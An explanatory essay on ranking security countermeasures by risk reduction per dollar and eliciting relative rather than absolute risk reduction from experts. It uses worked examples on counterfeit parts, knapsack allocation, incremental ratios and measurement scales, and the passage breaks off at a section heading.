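# Ranking countermeasures by risk reduction per unit of cost, and asking experts for relative instead of absolute risk reduction

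## The problem, the terms and a worked example

Countermeasure selection is the problem of how to spend a limited budget on protection against unwanted events. A countermeasure is anything that lowers the probability of such an event or the harm it does, such as a fence, an inspection or a second supplier. Defenders can almost never afford every candidate, so the choice depends on how much risk each one removes and what it costs. Prices are usually easy to find. For rare or deliberate events, estimates of risk reduction mostly come from experts, because there are few records to compute them from. An analyst can ask those experts for an absolute figure (so many dollars or deaths avoided a year) or a relative one (a third of the risk, whatever the risk is). Experts need to know less to give a relative figure, but it supports fewer decisions.

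Homeland security grants in the United States show the problem on a large scale. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) awards them, and its *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program (HSGP)* gives an expected total of $1,064,000,000: $394,250,000 for states, $584,250,000 for urban areas and $85,500,000 for a programme supporting localities near the border. A dollar that goes to one city cannot go to another. An article in CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal, describes American strategy as moving toward "risk-based prioritization" while resources shrink, which leaves less room for error in the estimates.

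Flood risk estimates are good because FEMA bases its flood maps on large sets of river-gauge readings, and anyone can later compare the mapped zones with actual floods. Terrorism risk estimates have no comparable data or check. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) noted that the most consequential decisions often have the least data behind them. Among the remedies it named was expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. The review also described how rough FEMA's risk formula for grants was. FEMA had set vulnerability to attack at 1.0 for every applicant because it lacked the staff and time to assess them individually. For most programmes it gave threat a weight of only 20%, and the result was close to a count of population.

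Even exact knowledge of each city's risk would not settle how to divide the money. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), a monograph on those same urban grants, illustrates this with New York and Des Moines, Iowa. New York may well face the greater risk, but dividing the money in proportion to risk would be a mistake if the countermeasures available in Des Moines achieved more per dollar. That could happen if returns in New York fell as spending there continued, or if attackers turned to places with weaker defences. RAND still recommended dividing the money roughly in proportion to risk, as the next best approach, because neither the methods nor the data existed to measure what the countermeasures achieved.

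### Risk, and what a countermeasure does to it

Risk analysts in this field write risk as a product of three factors:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability that an attack or other harmful event occurs in a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that the event does damage if it occurs. Consequence is the expected harm if it does damage. The product of these three is the expected loss, an average over everything that might happen in the period. The US Department of Homeland Security's official lexicon of risk terms (DHS, 2010) measures threat and vulnerability in the same way.

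Suppose a laptop maker faces a 15% chance each year that someone slips a batch of counterfeit parts into its supply, a 40% chance that such a batch ends up in finished machines, and a loss of $1 million if it does. The risk is 0.15 × 0.40 × $1,000,000, or $60,000 a year. This is an average, since the firm loses nothing in most years and $1 million in a bad one. RAND concedes that an average can misrepresent the risk of rare, extreme events, but uses it partly for simplicity and partly because estimates of the extremes depend so heavily on assumptions.

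The threat is usually the least reliable of the three numbers because it depends on the goals and capabilities of people who hide both, whereas engineers can study a target's vulnerability and model the damage. A second analyst might put the chance of a bad batch at 50%, agree with everything else, and arrive at $200,000 a year, and neither analyst could easily prove the other wrong.

Both figures estimate the baseline risk, R0, which is the risk before the defender adds the countermeasure, given the defences already in place. If the firm already buys only from authorised dealers, its baseline includes the benefit of that policy. The DHS lexicon has a separate entry for the risk that would exist with no controls at all. It warns that for crime and terrorism, this no-controls risk is a poor guide to what would happen if the controls were removed, because adversaries would change their behaviour.

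Egan, Menkov and Kantor, in *Eliciting Uncertain Resilience Information for Risk Mitigation* (2022), define the effectiveness of a countermeasure by what it leaves behind:

Remaining risk = (1 − E) × R0

Here E is the relative risk reduction, the fraction of the baseline risk R0 that the countermeasure removes. If E = 0.2 and R0 is $60,000 a year, the remaining risk is $48,000 a year. The absolute risk reduction is the amount removed, E × R0, which is $12,000 a year. Egan and colleagues treat E as uncertain and ask each expert for a whole probability distribution, but a single number is enough for the arithmetic below.

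This definition does not depend on how the countermeasure works. In an example from Egan and colleagues, a watchdog may catch a thief, which lowers vulnerability, or deter him, which lowers threat. Experts who disagree about which effect dominates may still agree on the product of threat and vulnerability. In the laptop firm's case, the remaining risk is $48,000 whether a measure cuts the threat from 15% to 12%, the vulnerability from 40% to 32%, or the loss from $1 million to $800,000.

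Relative risk reduction is easily confused with two other terms. One is "relative risk", which the DHS lexicon defines as the ratio of one risk to another. A countermeasure with a relative risk reduction of 0.2 therefore leaves a relative risk of 0.8 compared with the baseline. The other is a risk's baseline share, which is its baseline divided by the total baseline of all the risks under consideration. The lexicon calls this "normalized risk" and gives the example of three biological agents with expected fatalities of 10,000, 7,000 and 3,000, whose shares are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15.

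A numeraire is the unit an analyst uses to compare or add unlike things. Money is the usual choice. In the lexicon's example, a measure saves 20 lives a year on average and the analyst values each at $5 million, so its benefit is $100 million a year. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning and only the size of the unit is arbitrary. Dollars of loss form a ratio scale, but scores of 1, 2 and 3 for low, medium and high risk do not, so a fall from 2 to 1 does not mean that the risk has halved. Egan and colleagues let each expert think in any measure of loss that is a ratio scale, because "0% mitigation" and "100% mitigation" would otherwise mean nothing.

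The reduction-to-cost ratio is a countermeasure's risk reduction divided by its cost. A measure that costs $10,000 and prevents $12,000 of expected loss has a ratio of 1.2.

### Kantor's four claims

Three years before the study with Egan and Menkov, Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, had suggested that a defender can sometimes do without the baseline altogether. The setting is homeland security, where, as Kantor notes with relief, the United States has very little historical experience of terrorist attacks to learn from. Most of the paper concerns a different problem: how to obtain a probability distribution from an expert who is no statistician. Kantor's method asks for a low value, a 50-50 value and a high value and fits a curve, the "soft triangle", to the answers. The remarks on allocation come in the closing discussion and take up four sentences, each with its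 own claim:

1. Allocating scarce resources requires risk estimates that are either accurate or all inflated by the same factor.
2. Ratios of risk to cost drive the comparison of allocations, so a numeraire makes no difference, whether the analyst applies it to the costs, to the risks or to both.
3. Someone who only wants the best of several countermeasures can skip the size of the risk and ask experts directly how much each countermeasure reduces it.
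4. Where there are several risks to sum, they need a common numeraire, for costs and for impacts.

Kantor posted the paper on arXiv, which does not require peer review. Kantor makes these claims without proving them or testing them on numbers, and expects the methods to need "minor, and perhaps major adjustments" once real experts use them.

For allocation, "ratios of risk to cost" has to mean ratios of risk reduction to cost. Taken literally, the phrase would compare the size of a threat with the price of a countermeasure, and RAND's example of New York and Des Moines shows why that is the wrong comparison. Kantor holds both that the numeraire makes no difference and that risks need a common one. These claims are compatible because the first is about a conversion that applies to every option alike, while the second is about adding risks together, and nobody can add deaths to dollars without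 first deciding how many dollars a death is worth.

Kantor contrasts the defender with the insurance industry, which has "the most confident estimators". An insurer can overestimate a risk without losing money until a competitor estimates it more accurately and undercuts its premiums. The insurer still needs to estimate the absolute level of risk, because it has to set a price. A defender with a fixed budget and a list of options only has to rank them.

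In the later study, which DHS funded, the direct question was put to people who work with supply chains for information and communications hardware. One of the threats they considered was counterfeit parts. Some of their firms were worth billions of dollars and others less than $50 million. Two such firms might well agree that a measure halves their losses, even if those losses differed greatly in dollars.

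### Three countermeasures against counterfeit parts

In this worked example, counterfeit parts are the only threat, and the defender has three options. Countermeasure A costs $10,000 and removes 20% of the risk, B costs $40,000 and removes 50%, and C costs $50,000 and removes 65%. These could be measures such as careful examination of each part, checking serial numbers against a database, and cryptographic authentication of the firmware, which one focus group assessed in the study by Egan and colleagues. The costs and percentages are fictional. Each cost covers one year of protection, so it can be compared with a yearly loss, and each percentage is the risk removed when that countermeasure is used alone.

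Nobody knows the baseline risk, which the two analysts who disagreed about the threat estimated at $60,000 and $200,000 a year. The table gives the reduction-to-cost ratio for each estimate.

| Countermeasure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Percentage points removed per $10,000 | Loss avoided per dollar, baseline $60,000 | Loss avoided per dollar, baseline $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 20% | 20 | $1.20 | $4.00 |
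| B | $40,000 | 50% | 12.5 | $0.75 | $2.50 |
| C | $50,000 | 65% | 13 | $0.78 | $2.60 |

At the lower baseline, A prevents $12,000 of expected loss for $10,000, B prevents $30,000 for $40,000, and C prevents $39,000 for $50,000. At the higher baseline, they prevent $40,000, $100,000 and $130,000. The order by reduction per dollar is A, C, B in both cases, and also in the column of percentage points, which uses no baseline. Moving from $60,000 to $200,000 multiplies every ratio by three and a third, which leaves the order unchanged. The analysts can therefore disagree about the threat and still give the defender the same ranking.

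The experts' percentages alone would rank C first, then B, then A. Dividing by cost moves A to the top. A's lead is also much less sensitive to errors in the estimates than C's lead over B. C would overtake A only if A removed less than 13% of the risk instead of 20%, but B would overtake C if B removed 53% instead of 50%. Few experts could reliably tell those last two figures apart.

The ranking does not show whether the defender should buy any of the measures. If the baseline were only $30,000 a year, the order would still be A, C, B, but even A would cost $10,000 to prevent $6,000 of loss. At $60,000, only A would pay for itself. At $200,000, all three would, each considered on its own. A percentage reduction alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a measure is cost effective, which is the use the DHS lexicon gives to illustrate "absolute risk".

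The defender may also want to know how much risk two countermeasures would remove if bought together. Analysts call a set of countermeasures bought together a portfolio. The percentages for B and C add up to 115%, which is more than the total risk, so B and C must remove some of the same risk. The three separate figures don't show how large this overlap is.

Suppose the firm also fears extreme weather, and that for $10,000 it can diversify its transport and remove 30% of that risk. A removes 20% of the counterfeit risk for the same money, but which measure prevents more loss depends on the size of each risk. If weather costs the firm $20,000 a year on average and counterfeits cost it $60,000, the new measure prevents $6,000 of loss and A prevents $12,000. If those losses were reversed, the new measure would prevent $18,000 and A only $4,000.

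## Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost

A countermeasure can't save more than the size of the risk it targets, but some large risks have no countermeasure that works. Suppose the laptop maker also expects to lose $1 million a year to export bans, and the only proposed countermeasure is a $10,000 lobbying campaign that would change nothing. Dividing the size of the risk by the cost gives the campaign a score of 100, while countermeasure A, which costs the same and targets the $60,000 counterfeit risk, scores 6. Dividing the risk reduction by the cost instead gives the campaign a score of 0 and A a score of 1.2, so the company would fund A.

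Statins are a less extreme example from medicine. Doctors prescribe these drugs, which lower LDL cholesterol, to people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is high enough. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Statin Prioritisation Based on Absolute Risk Reduction for Primary Prevention*, Kohli-Lynch, Moran and colleagues point out that someone at lower risk but with high cholesterol may benefit as much as someone at higher risk with moderate cholesterol. Suppose a statin removes 40% of one patient's 10% risk and 25% of another's 16% risk. Both patients' risk falls by four percentage points, but a rule of treating only people above 15% would leave out the first patient.

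### Ranking risks by size

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began ranking risks by size in the late 1980s. Its staff compared the threats under the agency's authority in *Unfinished Business* (1987), and its Science Advisory Board followed with *Reducing Risk* (1990). Hammitt recounts in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* that the staff found the agency's spending followed the public's view of which risks were worst rather than the staff's. Indoor radon, hazardous air pollutants and climate change received less attention than the staff's ranking suggested they should. William Reilly, then head of the EPA, made such comparisons central to setting the agency's priorities, and all ten regional offices and many states carried out their own.

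The mismatch between spending and risk did not prove that the money was misallocated. Hammitt argues that ranking risks is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reducing them as far as resources allow. He draws a curve for each of three hypothetical risks, showing how much of the risk would remain at each level of spending. At the current level, the smallest risk has the steepest curve, so an extra dollar reduces risk most there. The largest risk comes next and the middle one last. An agency that prioritized the risks from largest to smallest would therefore get the order wrong, even if it had measured all three perfectly.

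The order can also depend on how the analyst groups the risks. Air pollution might rank high as a single entry, but if the analyst split it into ozone, particulates, carbon monoxide and other pollutants, some would rank near the top and others far down. Hammitt sees no principled way to choose the categories. Ranking countermeasures largely avoids this problem, because an analyst can assess each one separately and then group those with similar ratios of risk reduction to cost.

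Ranking risks by size takes much less information than ranking countermeasures, which requires an analyst to know how well each one works, what it costs and whether it makes some other risk worse. Hammitt therefore accepts ranking by size as a substitute when the largest risks are also the ones that fall fastest as spending rises. This tends to be true when reducing people's exposure costs about the same for each risk. RAND's fallback of dividing urban grants in proportion to risk works well only under a similar condition.

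Some organisations combine funding the worst risk first with funding the greatest reduction per dollar first. *Prime Value Method to Prioritize Risk Handing Strategies* (Noller and Venkatesh, 2007), written for a contractor to the US Department of Energy, describes these as the usual alternatives and proposes a score that combines both with the importance of the project and how soon the event could happen. In its worked example, reduction per dollar makes up about 42% of the score. A strategy that removes $0.60 of expected loss per dollar scores 0.059, while one that removes less than $0.05 per dollar scores 0.066, partly because its project is more important and its risk could materialise within a year. Adding points for importance rewards a strategy even if it does almost nothing to reduce risk. If losses on an important project matter more, the analyst can instead give those losses a higher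 value before dividing by cost.

Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets to Expensive Risk‐Reduction Opportunities*, simulated spending a budget on risks ranked by size, using simple formulas such as probability × impact and threat × vulnerability × consequence, and compared the results with the best possible use of the same money. He chose conditions that favoured the formulas. Their components were statistically independent and uniformly distributed, and reducing one risk never affected the reduction available on another. The formulas still achieved as little as 60% of the optimal risk reduction. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100% of the optimum at every budget except the smallest, which covered very few risks.

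The 60% is the low end of the results and comes from artificial data, so it does not predict what a real agency would lose. But the likely explanation applies beyond that data. Formulas that measure only the size of a risk leave out the price of reducing it, so they do not distinguish cheap remedies from expensive ones.

### Why the ratio works for divisible measures

The knapsack problem is to choose items with different weights and values so that their total value is as high as possible within a weight limit. For countermeasures, the weight is the cost, the value is the risk reduction, and the limit is the budget. In 1957 George Dantzig published a simple solution for divisible items. They are packed in descending order of value per unit of weight until the knapsack is full, with only part of the last item included if the whole does not fit.

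Suppose the laptop maker can inspect incoming parts at three plants. Full inspection would prevent $60,000 of loss a year at each plant and would cost $20,000 at the first, $30,000 at the second and $40,000 at the third, so the ratios of loss prevented to cost are 3, 2 and 1.5. The firm can inspect any share of the batches, with costs and savings in proportion. If it has $40,000, it should inspect every batch at the first plant and two-thirds of the batches at the second, which would prevent $100,000 of loss a year.

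No other division of the money prevents more loss. Moving $1,000 from the first plant to the second would give up $3,000 of prevented loss to gain $2,000, and moving $1,000 from the second to the third would give up $2,000 to gain $1,500. Martello and Toth prove the general result the same way in *0-1 Knapsack problem*. If a plan spends money on one measure while another with a higher ratio is not fully funded, shifting a little money to the measure with the higher ratio increases the total, so the plan cannot be the best.

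The proof assumes that the separate reductions add up, which they do not when measures overlap. It also assumes that half a measure brings half the benefit. This is probably false for inspection, because a sensible firm starts with its least trusted suppliers and gains less from each further batch. Suppose successive $10,000 steps in inspection spending prevent $50,000, $30,000 and $15,000 of loss at one plant, and $25,000, $20,000 and $10,000 at another. The firm can rank each step as a separate item. With $40,000 it buys the first two steps at each plant and prevents $125,000 of loss. A third step at the first plant would prevent only $15,000 of loss, less than the $20,000 prevented by the step it would have to replace.

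If the steps are very small, the rule becomes a condition on the last dollar spent. Let x₁ and x₂ be the spending at the two plants, and let r₁′ and r₂′ be the extra loss that one more dollar would prevent at each. At the best division,

r₁′(x₁) = r₂′(x₂) = λ

If the two sides were unequal, moving a dollar to the plant with the larger value would prevent more loss. A plant where even the first dollar prevents less than λ (lambda) receives nothing. The average return does not matter. In the example with $10,000 steps, the first plant averages $4.00 of prevented loss per dollar and the second $2.25, but the next step at the first plant would prevent only $1.50 per dollar, so its higher average is no reason to move money there.

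The step-by-step method depends on diminishing returns. If a fence is useless until it surrounds the whole site, the defender has to rank the complete fence as one item. A defender who ranked its sections separately would never start building, because the first sections prevent nothing.

### All-or-nothing measures

A defender who must buy whole measures can get a much worse result than necessary by choosing the measure with the best ratio of risk reduction to cost. Suppose the budget is 10, measure X costs 1 and reduces risk by 2, and measure Y costs 10 and reduces risk by 10. X has the better ratio, 2 against 1, but buying it leaves 9, which is too little for Y. The defender then reduces risk by 2 instead of 10. This shortfall has no upper limit. If the budget were 1,000 and Y cost 1,000 and reduced risk by 1,000, buying X first would still reduce risk by only 2.

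A simple check prevents the worst of this. The best plan with divisible measures sets a ceiling on what whole measures can achieve, because a buyer who can also buy fractions has more choice. That plan contains every measure in ratio order up to the first one that does not fit, plus a fraction of that one. If G is the value of the measures that fit and s is the full value of the first that does not, then

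Best possible total ≤ G + s

The larger of G and s is therefore at least half the best possible total. The defender can guarantee at least that much by comparing the ratio-ordered set with the best single measure within the budget and choosing whichever saves more. With X and Y, this method gives the best possible total, since Y alone saves 10 and the ratio-ordered set saves 2.

The result can be close to half of the best possible. Suppose the budget is 100, one measure costs 51 and saves 52, and two others each cost 50 and save 50. The first has a slightly better ratio, so the defender buys it and can't afford either of the others. This saves 52, which is also the most any single measure can save, while buying the other two would save 100.

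Buying in ratio order does much better in an example from Martello and Toth, which has eight items and a budget of 102. The first four items cost 72 and are worth 265. The fifth costs 40, which is more than the remaining 30, but the sixth costs exactly 30 and adds 15, bringing the total to the optimum of 280. Buying three-quarters of the fifth item instead would have brought the total to 295, so a buyer who did not know the optimum could still tell that 280 was at most 15 short of it.

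The gap shrinks when every measure costs little compared with the budget. According to *Approximation Algorithms*, a set of lecture notes, if no item costs more than a fraction ε of the budget, the ratio order achieves at least 1 − ε of the optimum. For example, if the most expensive countermeasure costs 5% of the budget, the defender gets at least 95% of the largest possible risk reduction. This is because the defender stops buying only when the remaining money can't cover the next measure, and by then at least 95% of the budget has gone to the measures with the best ratios. Cox's results fit this pattern, since his index did worse only when the budget covered very few risks.

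A computer can usually find the exact optimum for a list of a few dozen measures, using methods that date from the 1950s. The ratio order is still useful because the same list works for every budget, and a change in funding only moves the cut-off. The exact optimum can change completely with the budget. With X and Y, for example, a defender should buy X at a budget of 9, Y at 10, and both at 11. *When the Greedy Solution Solves a Class of Knapsack Problems* gives conditions under which the ratio order is also optimal, and a way to check them.

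A supplier's pricing can make costs rise in steps even when a measure can be applied one computer at a time. *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection* (2014) includes a case study from Cassidian CyberSecurity, an Airbus company, in which an anti-malware supplier charges €40,000 a year for up to 2,000 installed copies and €50,000 for up to 5,000. For a customer with 2,000 copies, one more costs €10,000 a year and the next 2,999 cost nothing. An analyst who ranked computers one at a time would probably reject the 2,001st and never reach the free ones. The analyst should instead compare the benefit of protecting all the extra computers with the €10,000.

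Ranking by the immediate ratio can also lead to worse decisions when a defender will make the same choice many times. Hammitt considers two equally priced technologies for cleaning up contaminated sites. Suppose the standard one always removes 60% of a site's risk, while a new one has an even chance of removing all of it or none. At a single site, the standard technology is better, because it removes 60% of the risk and the new one removes 50% on average. Now suppose there are two sites, and a trial at the first shows for certain whether the new technology works. Trying the new technology first, then using the better one at the second site, removes an average of 130% of one site's risk in total, compared with 120% for using the standard technology at both. With ten sites, the trial is worthwhile unless the standard technology removes more than about 91% of a site's risk.

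### Choosing one option from several

Some countermeasures can't be used together. Suppose the laptop maker can use only one of A, B and C, perhaps because all three need the same place on the production line. A (20% of the risk for $10,000) has the best ratio, but choosing it means giving up the larger reductions from B (50% for $40,000) and C (65% for $50,000). The firm therefore needs the incremental ratio, which is the additional risk reduction divided by the additional cost of moving from one option to a more expensive one.

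Going from A to B removes another 30 percentage points for $30,000, or 10 points per $10,000. Going from B to C removes another 15 points for $10,000. Anyone who considers the move to B worth the money should therefore find the move from B to C even more worthwhile, so B is never the right place to stop if the firm can afford C. The remaining choice is whether to go directly from A to C, which removes 45 points for $40,000, or 11.25 points per $10,000.

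On a graph of risk removed against cost, a straight line from A to C passes through 53.75% at $40,000. B lies below it, at 50%. Health economists call this extended dominance. A firm with several plants can reach points on the line by mixing A and C. If it has four similar plants, using A at one and C at three costs $160,000, the same as using B at all four, and removes 53.75% of the risk on average. A firm with one plant and exactly $40,000 cannot mix A and C, so B is its best choice.

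Incremental ratios also let the firm compare these options with unrelated measures. With a baseline of $200,000, A prevents $4.00 of loss per dollar spent. Replacing A with C prevents another $90,000 for an extra $40,000, or $2.25 per dollar, so an unrelated measure that prevents $2.40 per dollar should come before that upgrade. Using C's overall ratio of $2.60 would reverse this order because that ratio includes savings that A already provides at a lower price.

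Statin guidelines involve the same kind of choice, because each can set only one risk threshold for treatment. Researchers compare thresholds by dividing the extra cost by the extra health gained, so a lower figure is better. They measure health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how healthy they are. In a model based on Scottish data, lowering the threshold from a 20% risk to a 10% risk made almost 50% more people eligible and cost £12,300 per QALY gained (Medical Xpress, 2022). For the United States, Cardiovascular Business' *Statins are cost-effective based on ACC/AHA guidelines* describes a comparison of 12 thresholds, from treating everyone to treating no one. A threshold of 7.5% cost $37,000 per additional QALY, below the usual limits of $50,000 to $150,000. An average over all treated patients could make a low threshold look like better value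 than it is, because treating the highest-risk patients gains more health for the same money than treating the last group to become eligible.

### Ratio or net benefit

With a fixed budget, the defender works down the ranked list until the money runs out. Without one, the usual test is net benefit, the value of the risk reduction minus its cost. *Economy-Based Countermeasure Decisions* (Kilgore and Clemens, 2008) applies this test to moving a $13 million work of art 2,900 miles. Using accident rates per mile, it estimates an expected loss of $1,244 by truck and $452 by air. Flying would reduce the expected loss by 64%, or $792, but would cost $5,800 more, so the truck is the better choice. At the same accident rates, flying would be worth the extra cost only for a work valued at more than about $95 million.

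When measures are independent and the budget is unlimited, the ratio and net benefit lead to the same choices, because net benefit is positive exactly when the ratio is above 1. They can lead to different choices when the options exclude each other. The table shows the yearly net benefit of A, B and C for three baselines.

| Baseline risk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $2,000 | −$10,000 | −$11,000 |
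| $90,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 | $8,500 |
| $200,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |

A has the highest ratio at every baseline, but buying it gives the highest net benefit only when the baseline is between $50,000 and about $88,900. Below that range, none of the three is worth buying, and above it, C is the better choice. The shortcut Kantor suggested, leaving out the size of the risk, therefore works if the options cost the same or if the defender wants the largest reduction that a fixed budget will buy. It does not work for a firm that can choose between A and C and has other uses for the $40,000 difference in cost.

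When the budget is fixed, ranking measures by net benefit can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the budget is $100,000. One measure costs $100,000 and prevents $180,000 of loss, for a net benefit of $80,000. Ten others cost $10,000 each and prevent $30,000 each, for a net benefit of $20,000 apiece. Ranking by net benefit picks the large measure, although the ten small ones together would prevent $300,000 of loss.

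Adjusting the price of money reconciles the two rules. Martello and Toth describe a method that charges λ for every unit of cost and accepts each measure for which

Risk reduction − λ × Cost > 0

The right λ is the ratio of the first measure that the budget cannot fully cover. In the three-plant example, with a $40,000 budget, that measure was inspection at the second plant, so λ was 2. Another measure costing $10,000 would have to prevent more than $20,000 of loss to displace any of that inspection. If the firm can raise or return money freely, λ is 1 and the test becomes ordinary net benefit.

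Another weakness of ratios is that they depend on whether the analyst treats a drawback as a cost or as a negative benefit. Suppose a screening measure costs $10,000, prevents $40,000 of loss and causes $10,000 of production delays. Adding the delays to the cost gives 40,000 ÷ 20,000, or 2. Subtracting them from the benefit gives 30,000 ÷ 10,000, or 3. A rival measure that costs $10,000 and prevents $25,000 of loss, with no delays, has a ratio of 2.5, so it ranks above screening under the first method and below it under the second. The net benefit is $20,000 for screening and $15,000 for the rival under both methods.

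Ranking by this ratio is a way to get the most from a limited resource, such as a security budget, so the denominator should include only what uses up that resource. The analyst should subtract other drawbacks from the benefit, including production delays that the security budget does not pay for and harm from other risks that the countermeasure makes worse.

Kilgore and Clemens mix up costs in a second example. A manufacturer of rocket motors is considering an $8,360 device that stops a blending machine before its mixing vanes break. Over eight years the device would cut the expected number of breakages from 16 to 6, at $1,288 each, which saves $1,610 a year. With future costs discounted at 10% a year, they put the total cost at $14,602 with the device and $14,823 without it. That makes the device about $220 cheaper, but they recommend against it because dividing $14,602 by the yearly saving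 gives a payback period of nine years, which is longer than the machine will be in use. But the $14,602 includes the remaining breakages and the maintenance, which they had already allowed for when they calculated the saving. The firm has to recover only the $8,360 purchase price, which takes 5.2 years, or about 7.7 with discounting.

Comparing the two totals avoids that error, but the result still depends on which costs are assigned to each option. Kilgore and Clemens list $205 a year for maintaining the device but count it under both options, installing the device and doing nothing. If the machine needs no such maintenance without the device, installing it costs about $870 more than doing nothing, and they were right to reject it.

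## When the unit of measurement drops out of the comparison

The laptop maker's ranking of A, C, B stayed the same when the baseline rose from $60,000 to $200,000, and a short proof shows that the same would happen with any other numbers. Let countermeasure i reduce risk by rᵢ at a cost of cᵢ. Now multiply every risk by a positive number a and every cost by a positive number b. The new reduction-to-cost ratio is

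(a × rᵢ) / (b × cᵢ) = (a/b) × (rᵢ/cᵢ)

Every ratio changes by the same positive factor, a/b, so the order does not change. The proportion between any two ratios does not change either, because dividing one by the other cancels a/b.

The two units can even be of different kinds. Suppose counterfeit parts ruin laptops worth $500 each. With a baseline of $200,000, A saves 80 laptops a year, B saves 200 and C saves 260. That is 8, 5 and 5.2 laptops per $1,000 spent, or $4.00, $2.50 and $2.60 of loss prevented per dollar. A's ratio is 1.6 times B's in either unit. In this sense, Kantor is right that a numeraire makes no difference. Economists disagree about whether the choice of numeraire matters when gains and losses fall on different people, but here one conversion rate applies to every option.

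For a single threat, the unknown baseline R0 is the common factor a. Since rᵢ = Eᵢ × R0, the ratio rᵢ/cᵢ equals R0 × (Eᵢ/cᵢ), and R0 is the same for every countermeasure. An error in the threat, the vulnerability or the consequence therefore doesn't change the ranking either. Several threats with different baselines have no such common factor.

The proof also covers choices that do not follow the ratio order. If the reductions are additive, the best portfolio of all-or-nothing measures stays the best, as long as the analyst converts the budget along with the costs. The gaps between ratios change with the baseline, however, and A's ratio exceeds C's by $1.40 per dollar at the higher baseline but by $0.42 at the lower one.

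### Which statements survive a change of unit

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how an analyst can change the numbers without losing the information they carry. On a ratio scale, such as length, the analyst can only multiply by a positive constant, as when converting inches to feet. On an interval scale, such as Fahrenheit or Celsius, the analyst can also add a constant, because the zero point is a convention. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the analyst can substitute any numbers that keep the same order.

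Measurement theorists call a statement meaningful if no permitted change of scale changes whether it is true. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, give the example that 80°F is twice 40°F, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.67 and 4.44 degrees, which do not have that ratio. "Twice as hot" is therefore not meaningful on these scales. If a statement involves several scales, its truth must stay the same when each scale is changed independently.

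"A prevents more loss per dollar than C" passes this test because the proof lets a and b differ, but "A prevents more loss than it costs" fails. The second statement is true when both amounts are in dollars, since A prevents 40,000 and costs 10,000, but false when losses are counted in laptops, since A then prevents 80 and still costs 10,000. It is meaningful only if losses and costs must be in the same unit, so that a = b. A defender can therefore rank countermeasures without a common unit for losses and costs, but needs one to decide whether a countermeasure is worth its price.

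A meaningful statement can still be false or irrelevant. In the lecture slides *Measurement of Pollution*, Roberts (2009) gives the example "I weigh 1000 times what the Statue of Liberty weighs", which is meaningful because it is false in every unit. The slides also describe an index from the early 1970s that added up air pollutants by weight. Carbon monoxide made up more than half of the total, whatever the unit of weight. But carbon monoxide does far less harm than the same weight of nitrogen oxides, and in an index that accounted for this difference, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%.

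Dividing the size of a risk by the cost of a countermeasure has the same weakness, because the useless lobbying campaign would outscore A in any currency. The proof rules out one kind of error, but it can't show that the analyst picked the right quantity to compare.

Statisticians still dispute how far the type of scale should restrict the analysis. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues recount that Stevens held that the scale determines which statistical methods are permissible, while critics reply that the methods apply regardless of where the numbers came from. *Measured Inference* describes an intermediate position, taken by Marcus-Roberts and Roberts in 1987, that analysts may calculate any statistic but only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest. That position is enough for choosing countermeasures, because calculating an average score does no harm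 unless someone spends money based on it.

### Shared errors

An estimate that is three times too high has the same effect on the arithmetic as a unit one-third the size. Kantor uses this to argue that allocation needs estimates that are "either accurate, or all inflated by the same factor". Meeting that condition is enough to keep the order right, but a particular list of countermeasures may not need it. Suppose i truly has a higher ratio than j, and the analyst inflates their risk reductions by aᵢ and aⱼ. The order reverses only if

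aⱼ/aᵢ > (rᵢ/cᵢ) / (rⱼ/cⱼ)

The right-hand side is about 1.54 for A and C but only 1.04 for C and B, so A's lead over C is much safer than C's lead over B. Kantor's condition must hold for the analyst to get the proportions right as well as the order.

Unequal factors can also come from timing. Suppose two measures each cost $10,000 today. One prevents $12,000 of loss this year, and the other prevents $12,500 three years from now. If the analyst discounts future savings at 10% a year, the second measure's benefit falls to about $9,400, and the first ranks higher.

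An error that adds the same amount to every countermeasure's benefit or cost can still change the order. Suppose a consultant credits every measure with $30,000 of avoided brand damage that none of them provides. At a baseline of $200,000, the ratios become $7.00 for A, $3.25 for B and $3.20 for C. B overtakes C because the same $30,000 adds more per dollar spent on a cheaper measure. Leaving out a fixed cost can matter even more. If every purchase also takes $10,000 of staff time that the analyst forgot, the true ratios are $2.00 for A, $2.00 for B and $2.17 for C, so C should have come first.

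Roberts shows the same problem in choosing a route. A direct road is 15 long, and a detour has two legs of 2 and 4, so the detour is shorter. Multiplying every length by 3 and adding 100 makes the direct road 145 and the detour 218, because the detour includes the added constant twice. Similarly, if the same error were added to each measure's estimate, a portfolio of ten small measures would include it ten times, while one large measure would include it once.

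Experts can add a constant without meaning to. Suppose an expert thinks about how much risk each measure leaves and always puts it at half the true amount. The true figures are 80% for A, 50% for B and 35% for C, so the expert says 40%, 25% and 17.5%. All three errors share a factor of two. But the implied reductions are now 60%, 75% and 82.5%, which is

Estimated E = 0.5 + 0.5 × True E

Per $10,000 of cost, A removes 60 percentage points, B removes 18.75 and C removes 16.5. B again ranks above C, even though the expert made the same proportional mistake about each. Kantor's condition preserves the ranking only if the shared factor applies to the risk reduction, not to the remaining risk.

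### Scores that are only ordinal

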